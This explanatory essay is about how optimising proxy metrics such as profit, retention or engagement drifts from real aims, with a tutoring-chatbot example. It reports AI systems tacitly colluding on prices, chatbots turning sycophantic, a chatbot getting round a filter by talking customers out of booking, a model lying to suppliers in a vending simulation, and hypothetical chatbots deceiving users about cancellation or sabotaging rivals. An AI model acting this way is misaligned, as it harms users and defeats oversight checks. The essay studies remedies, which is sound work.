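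The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to lower its price for one period, the other lowered its price too, and both then returned to high prices over several periods. Given the demand in the experiment, this punishment makes undercutting unprofitable. If both companies charge the monopoly price, each earns about 0.337 per period. A company that makes the most profitable price cut earns 0.412, a gain of about 0.07. If both then spend even one period at the competitive price, each earns only 0.223. With δ at 0.95, that period costs the undercutting company about 0.11 in today's money, which is more than it gained.

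Most companies would welcome this result, because the proxy worked as they wanted. Their programs earned them more money by charging customers more, and no one had agreed to raise prices. American law generally requires an agreement before it treats high prices as price-fixing, so the companies may not be fined. The teaching company is an exception, because it also wants people to learn. In the same model, about 6% of potential buyers buy from neither company at the competitive price, compared with 27% at the monopoly price. A tutoring program that learned to charge the monopoly price would shut out about a fifth of potential students.

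Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language models also set prices above the competitive level. They had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of cooperating. Small changes in the instructions affected prices, which were lower when the instructions pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The agents' written plans often mentioned a wish to avoid price wars. As with the vending machines, this is evidence about finished models instructed to seek profit, not models trained on it. The agents needed only a few hundred periods to reach high prices, so slowness is not a reason for comfort here.

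Q-learning programs need far longer, typically hundreds of thousands of periods or more. A shop that changed its price once a day would take about 1,400 years to complete 500,000 periods. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined the algorithm in detail in 2022 and saw no immediate reason for alarm. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but it would then have to guess how its rivals' programs behave.

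Other economists have questioned whether the programs learn to collude at all. Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that high prices can result from programs that stop exploring too early, and so never discover that a lower price would earn more. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices ended up high when programs learned only from the price they had charged, but close to competitive when the programs also worked out what other prices would have earned. Whether programs are punishing each other or have merely stopped experimenting matters to a regulator looking for evidence of punishment, but customers pay the same high price in both cases.

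The best evidence from a real market comes from a study by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu of German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Among stations that adopted the software, profit margins rose at those with competitors nearby but not at those without. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This is what one would expect if the programs had learned to avoid undercutting each other. The economists had to infer from sudden changes in pricing patterns which stations used the software. They also couldn't see how it worked, so it may have been nothing like Q-learning.

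## Ways to keep the proxy tied to the aim

The companies in the pricing experiments had little to fix, because their programs' reward was the profit they wanted. For the teaching company, the right fix depends on why the reward doesn't track learning, since fixing one problem does little for the others. A two-week test may miss what happens over a year, clicks may not reflect what students think of a lesson, and training may have found an action that nobody considered.

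### Google's study of ad blindness

A search engine can usually raise today's revenue by showing more ads. But people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ad blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a way to measure this slow reaction and use short-run results to estimate long-run revenue.

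The immediate effect of extra ads changes with the season and with other updates to the search engine, and these changes can hide the much smaller effect of users' learning. Running an A/B test for longer didn't solve this, so the researchers added a period after the test in which both groups saw the same ads. Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what they had seen before.

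This gives no results until the test ends, which can take months, so they also made a comparison each day during the test. They randomly chose a new set of browsers that normally saw the usual ads and showed them the extra ads for that day only. They then compared how often people clicked in this set and in another set that had been seeing the extra ads for weeks. Both sets saw the same thing that day, so a difference in clicking showed what people had learned from the weeks of exposure.

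Across ten changes to the ad system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose extra ads raise clicks by 10% at first, but users eventually become 12% less willing to click, with a time constant of 60 days. Clicks on day *t*, relative to before, are

1.10 × [1 − 0.12 × (1 − e^(−t/60))].

Clicks are up 7% on day 14, roughly back where they started on day 90, and down 3% in the long run. A company that decided after two weeks would launch a change that loses money.

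Google used its results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures of ad quality. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), makes the more cautious general claim that fewer ads could have a neutral or even positive long-term effect on business.

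This is Google's own account, and the model had few data points because each one took a study of about three months. The model also couldn't predict reactions to changes in the page's design very well. Three months may also be too short. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of extra ads after a year could be more than double those at two months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms.

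### Predicting the long run from the short run

Most companies can't wait a year before each launch. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to predict a long-term outcome from several short-term ones. A company first uses old records to learn how the short-term measures predict the outcome, then applies the prediction to a new experiment. In the simplest, linear case,

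predicted long-term effect = β₁ × (effect on measure 1) + β₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …,

where each β comes from the old records and each effect from the experiment. Suppose that among the tutoring company's past students, each extra lesson in the first week went with a retention rate 2 points higher after a year, and each extra day of use with a rate 3 points higher. If a new version adds 0.5 lessons and 0.4 days, the predicted gain is 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2 points.

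The prediction is valid under three assumptions. The experiment must assign people fairly, which randomisation ensures. The change must affect the long-term outcome only through the measures in the index. And the link between these measures and the outcome must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of records. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. With six quarters of data, their estimates came close to the true long-term effects, and the standard errors for employment were 35% smaller than with the long-term data.

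A chatbot can easily break the second assumption. If the new version falsely tells students in their third month that cancelling means losing their certificates, retention rises but nothing changes in the first week, so the index doesn't detect the lie. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes that continued exposure is common in experiments and can affect users after the short window has closed. This is always possible when a change to a product is permanent.

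The third assumption fails when a company starts aiming at the short-term measure. One workshop participant gave Sigerson and colleagues the example of a team that finds a correlation between engagement on day 7 and on day 60, and then sends notifications every seven days. Engagement on day 7 would go up, but it would no longer be a good predictor of engagement on day 60.

Simple short-term measures often work well anyway. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The paper argues that faster testing probably makes up for the lost reliability. Two months is not very long, though, and the exceptions matter more here than the average. Workshop participants thought effects seldom change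 sign over time, but that reversals are more common for changes to content quality, aggressive monetisation in games, and pricing.

Several of the reversals they cite come from feeds and search. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. When Facebook sent fewer, more relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher after a year. Bing deliberately made its search results worse for some users, who searched more but gradually came back less often. That experiment supports what Microsoft's researchers had inferred from the earlier Bing bug.

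### Why long-run retention can reward dependence

In all these cases, the harm eventually appeared in a number the company already cared about. But measuring over a longer period doesn't help if the harm keeps people coming back. Suppose one tutoring chatbot makes a student fluent in a language in eight months, and then she cancels. Another supplies every sentence she needs, so she never learns to manage without it and stays for three years. At a profit of $15 a month, both earn $90 in the first six months, but over three years the first earns $120 and the second $540.

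Over a six-month horizon, the company would be indifferent between the two products, but over three years it would strongly prefer the one that teaches less. The same problem affects any product that people stop needing once it has worked, such as a dating app or a chatbot that helps someone through a divorce. To detect this problem, the company needs to measure how well people do without the product.

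### Asking people instead of watching them

A company can use surveys to learn why someone watched or clicked. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about single items, such as "Is this post worth your time?" A platform can survey a random sample of users, so the answers don't come mainly from the small group who do most of the clicking.

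Few people see a survey about any given post, so platforms train a model to predict the answers and use its predictions in ranking. One platform said the predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, which means they explain only 4% of the variation. A weak signal can still help when there are many posts to choose from. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the post with the highest prediction out of 100 will on average get answers about half a standard deviation better than a random post. This assumes the correlation holds for the highest predictions, where proxies tend to fail.

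The measured effects are modest. When Facebook included predicted "worth your time" survey answers in its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days. In another test, Facebook used clicks on the "X" that hides a post to predict what people would dislike. The "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Several platforms said that some of their survey predictions also correlated with better long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

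Surveys have their own weaknesses. People rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, so YouTube has offered mostly positive options, up to "absolutely outstanding". A platform can also search for an innocuous question that justifies a change it already has in mind, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

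Asking users about the whole product avoids some of these problems but gives a much weaker signal. Most changes to ranking don't affect general satisfaction enough for a platform to detect, and effects on well-being or political hostility are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Settings that let users control their feeds are a poor substitute because few people use them. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

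A chatbot company that uses surveys should also consider waiting to send them until users have seen how the advice worked out. A student who has just been told by the chatbot that her essay is wonderful will probably say the conversation was worth her time. If the company asks a week after her teacher has marked the essay, her answer will better reflect the quality of the advice. Kleinberg and colleagues' test, which compares satisfaction across sessions of different lengths, could also use these delayed answers.

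### Offering something users might love

A company can sometimes serve users better without asking them anything. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that shows a user two items at each visit. Popular items have the same average value, *V*, for everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small fraction *p* of users and −1 to the rest, so they are worth nothing on average. The user picks one of the two items or leaves, and random variation in taste affects each choice. If the items have average values V₁ and V₂, the chance that she picks one of them is

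(e^V₁ + e^V₂) / (1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂).

When *p* is small enough, the platform gets the most engagement by always showing two popular items, so it never finds out which users would have loved the niche ones. This loss doesn't show up in engagement, because a user who picks something she mildly likes counts as much as one who picks something she loves.

The researchers' alternative, called PEAR, begins by offering the user one popular and one niche item. After each choice, it updates the probability that she is a niche lover. If that probability falls below *p*, PEAR shows her only popular items from then on. The table compares PEAR with the engagement-maximising policy when V = 1 and *p* is close to zero. δ is the weight on the next period relative to the current one.

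| δ | Change in engagement | Change in users' utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

The experiment does little harm because it is short. About 91% of users who dislike niche items pass over the first one, and PEAR then stops offering such items. For the tutoring company, this might mean offering every student one lesson in medical Spanish. Most would ignore it, but a nurse might find it far more useful than another restaurant dialogue.

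The size of the gain depends heavily on the value assumed for niche items. If *p* is 1%, a niche item is worth 99 to the users who love it, while a popular one is worth 1. Almost all of the 53% gain goes to that 1% of users, and everyone else is very slightly worse off. In simulations with less extreme tastes and no prior knowledge of them, a similar policy still often raised utility a lot with little loss of engagement.

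PEAR fixes a failure to discover what users prefer. Besbes and colleagues assume that users choose what they value most, and leave inconsistent preferences to future work. If the niche item were a video that is hard to resist, a user might pick it on impulse every time, and PEAR would treat the video as what she valued most.

### Measures that can block a launch

A company can keep its main metric but refuse to launch a version that improves it while doing badly on a guardrail metric, such as the engagement measures in Bing's ad test. This check doesn't change the reward, so training may keep producing versions that fail it.

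A change that shows no significant harm in a test may still do some harm, which people often overlook. Suppose the tutoring company's tests can reliably detect a fall of half a percentage point in the share of students who finish a course. Twenty changes that each lower it by 0.3 points could easily pass one by one and together lower it by six points. To catch such losses, many platforms keep a random group of users on the old version, typically for 6 to 12 months, and compare them with everyone else. Facebook used such a group to study its quality measures. Users whose feeds had fewer of these measures were more active after a month, with about 0.4% more views, but less active after two years.

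Guardrails for chatbots need to cover behaviour that users don't complain about. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests looked good. In one simple test, a chatbot gets the same essay twice, once presented as the user's work and once as a stranger's. If it praises the essay more when told the user wrote it, it is flattering the user. Testers can detect this without knowing how good the essay is.

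Such a test catches only the flattery that its questions bring out. It could miss a chatbot that misbehaves with only a few susceptible users, like those in Williams and colleagues' simulations. Repeated attempts weaken a test further, because submitting slightly different versions until one passes amounts to training on the test by hand. If the test catches 80% of sycophantic versions, the company will need only five attempts on average to get one through.

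### Writing the aim down

A written specification addresses an earlier step, turning what the company wants into something its staff and graders can check. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that one section of the Model Spec states the company's intention to train for what helps the user, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about someone's well-being is. It also says that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake.

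These documents make it easier to call a behaviour a fault. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI could not plausibly claim that it had wanted this, because its rules already discouraged sycophancy. The rules can also be used directly in training, if graders or models score replies against them. But the word "non-beneficial" doesn't settle the difficult question of who decides whether time spent benefits the user.

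Evidence that training achieves these aims is limited. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the opposite, it can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. OpenAI has released test scenarios covering as much of the Spec as possible, and reports that newer models comply more. It believes most of the improvement is real, although some comes from judging older models by newer rules. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, also reported progress and room to improve.

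Neither result tests the commitment on revenue. OpenAI says that commitment goes beyond directly measurable behaviour to the intentions behind training. A reply can be polite, accurate and in line with every rule, and still come from a version the company chose because it raised daily use. An outsider would need to see the training reward and the launch decisions to check this. The Spec also covers the model rather than the whole product, so a chatbot could follow it perfectly inside an app that sends guilt-inducing notifications.

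Anthropic's document has similar limits. It sets very high standards of honesty, yet Claude Opus 5.5, released eight months later, lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' vending simulation. The model was in a simulation and had been told to maximise profit, which is an unusual setting, but a written aim ought to make a difference there.

### Limiting what the system can do

The remaining remedies leave the proxy as it is and restrict how far the system can push it. The simplest is to limit the actions the system can take. For example, the tutoring chatbot can't hide the cancel button if it can't change the cancellation page. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this helps when it stops an attribute the proxy omits, such as honesty, from falling so far that the loss would outweigh the gains elsewhere.

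Restricting a chatbot's actions works better for tools than for words. A company can remove the chatbot's access to billing, but the chatbot can still make false statements about billing. Training may also lead it to a similar action that isn't blocked. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, a filter stopped false confirmations, but the chatbot began talking customers out of booking.

Another approach is to keep the system close to behaviour the company already knows. The tutoring chatbot ordinarily uses each of its three harmless actions 33% of the time and guilt-inducing reminders 1% of the time. If it maximises profit while the company limits χ², the measure of distance from ordinary behaviour in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, the invented scores used earlier give the following results.

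| Limit on χ² | Better explanations | Guilt-inducing reminders | Change in profit | Change in aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 1.7% | +0.26 | +0.23 |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | +1.03 | +0.80 |
| 10 | 69% | 31% | +1.29 | −0.21 |
| 99 | 0% | 100% | +1.98 | −2.97 |

Profit is a safe target under a tight limit on the chatbot's χ² divergence from its ordinary behaviour, and a very good one under a moderate limit. The limit also rules out the hidden cancel button, because the chatbot has never used it and any use would make χ² infinite. This protection works only if the ordinary behaviour is acceptable and profit correlates with the company's aim when the chatbot behaves that way.

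Companies can lose this protection by updating the starting point. If the tutoring company applies the strictest limit, 0.1, but uses the latest chatbot as the new starting point each month, reminders reach 8% of actions in the fourth month and about 36% in the seventh. By then the aim score is lower than at the start, although no month's change exceeded the limit. The type of penalty matters too. Kwa and colleagues showed that a penalty on KL divergence, which is more common in practice, can fail to preserve any benefit if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

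Stopping training early works when the true score rises before it falls, as it did in Gao and colleagues' curves. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty gave no better gold scores, their stand-in for the true score, than stopping early did. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the proxy score keeps rising after the true score has started to fall. A company can measure the true score at intervals with a costly test. Without such a test, it needs some guarantee about how wrong the proxy can be.

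In 2023, Jacek Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping training while each step is still guaranteed to improve the aim. The rule treats the proxy and the aim as arrows, as in Baker's model of bonuses, and assumes the angle between them is at most θ. A training step less than 90° − θ from the proxy must be less than 90° from the aim, so it improves the aim. Early steps usually point in almost the same direction as the proxy, but later ones turn away from it as the system runs into limits on what it can do. Training should stop when the angle between the step and the proxy reaches 90° − θ. In the earlier example of teaching and reminding, the cosine was 0.6, so θ is about 53° and the company can trust only steps within 37° of the proxy. The rule is safe but may stop training too soon, and the company still has to know θ.

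Early stopping also limits optimisation only within a single training run, so a company that then keeps the version with the best retention is still optimising for retention.

### A plan for the tutoring company

Suppose the teaching company judges new versions by profit per student over a full year, net of refunds, and runs some of its tests for that long. As a guardrail, it requires that, among students who start to cancel, the share who finish within two minutes does not fall. Every three months it gives a speaking test to a random sample of students on each version it is comparing. These invented figures show the effect of four actions.

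| Action | First three months | Full year | Cancellation guardrail | Speaking test | What excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt-inducing reminders | +$9 | −$9 | No change | No change | One-year profit |
| Hidden cancel button | +$5 | +$0.50 | Much worse | No change | Guardrail |
| Easier lessons | +$2 | +$10 | No change | 0.2 standard deviations lower | Speaking test |
| Sabotage of a rival's service | +$9 | +$30 | No change | No change | None of the three |

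The reminders earn an extra $3 a month until students mute the app, then lose $2 a month as those students leave. The reminders would pass a three-month test but fail a one-year test.

Hiding the cancel button earns $6 in the first month and loses $0.50 in each of the next eleven as word spreads, so it still looks slightly profitable after a year. An A/B test might not show even those losses, because the rumours also reach students who have the old version. The guardrail, which tracks students who start to cancel and then stop, reveals the problem within days. It would also reveal the false claim about certificates, because students who believed the claim would abandon their cancellations.

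Easier lessons pass both checks because students like them and remain free to leave. Only the speaking test detects the harm. The company needs about 400 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. It should also test people who have left, because excluding them would remove the best results of a version that makes students fluent quickly. Students should take the test without the chatbot, with new questions each time and examiners who don't know which version they used. The company should keep the scores out of the reward, because a chatbot trained on them might learn to drill the phrases that examiners like.

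No measure of the company's own students will detect sabotage of a rival, so the company has to prevent it by giving the chatbot no access to systems outside the app and having someone review any new tool before it is connected.

Even with the speaking test, the company has to act on the result to keep easier lessons out. The teaching company would reject them, giving up $10 a student. The screen-time company could get the same result and launch them anyway.
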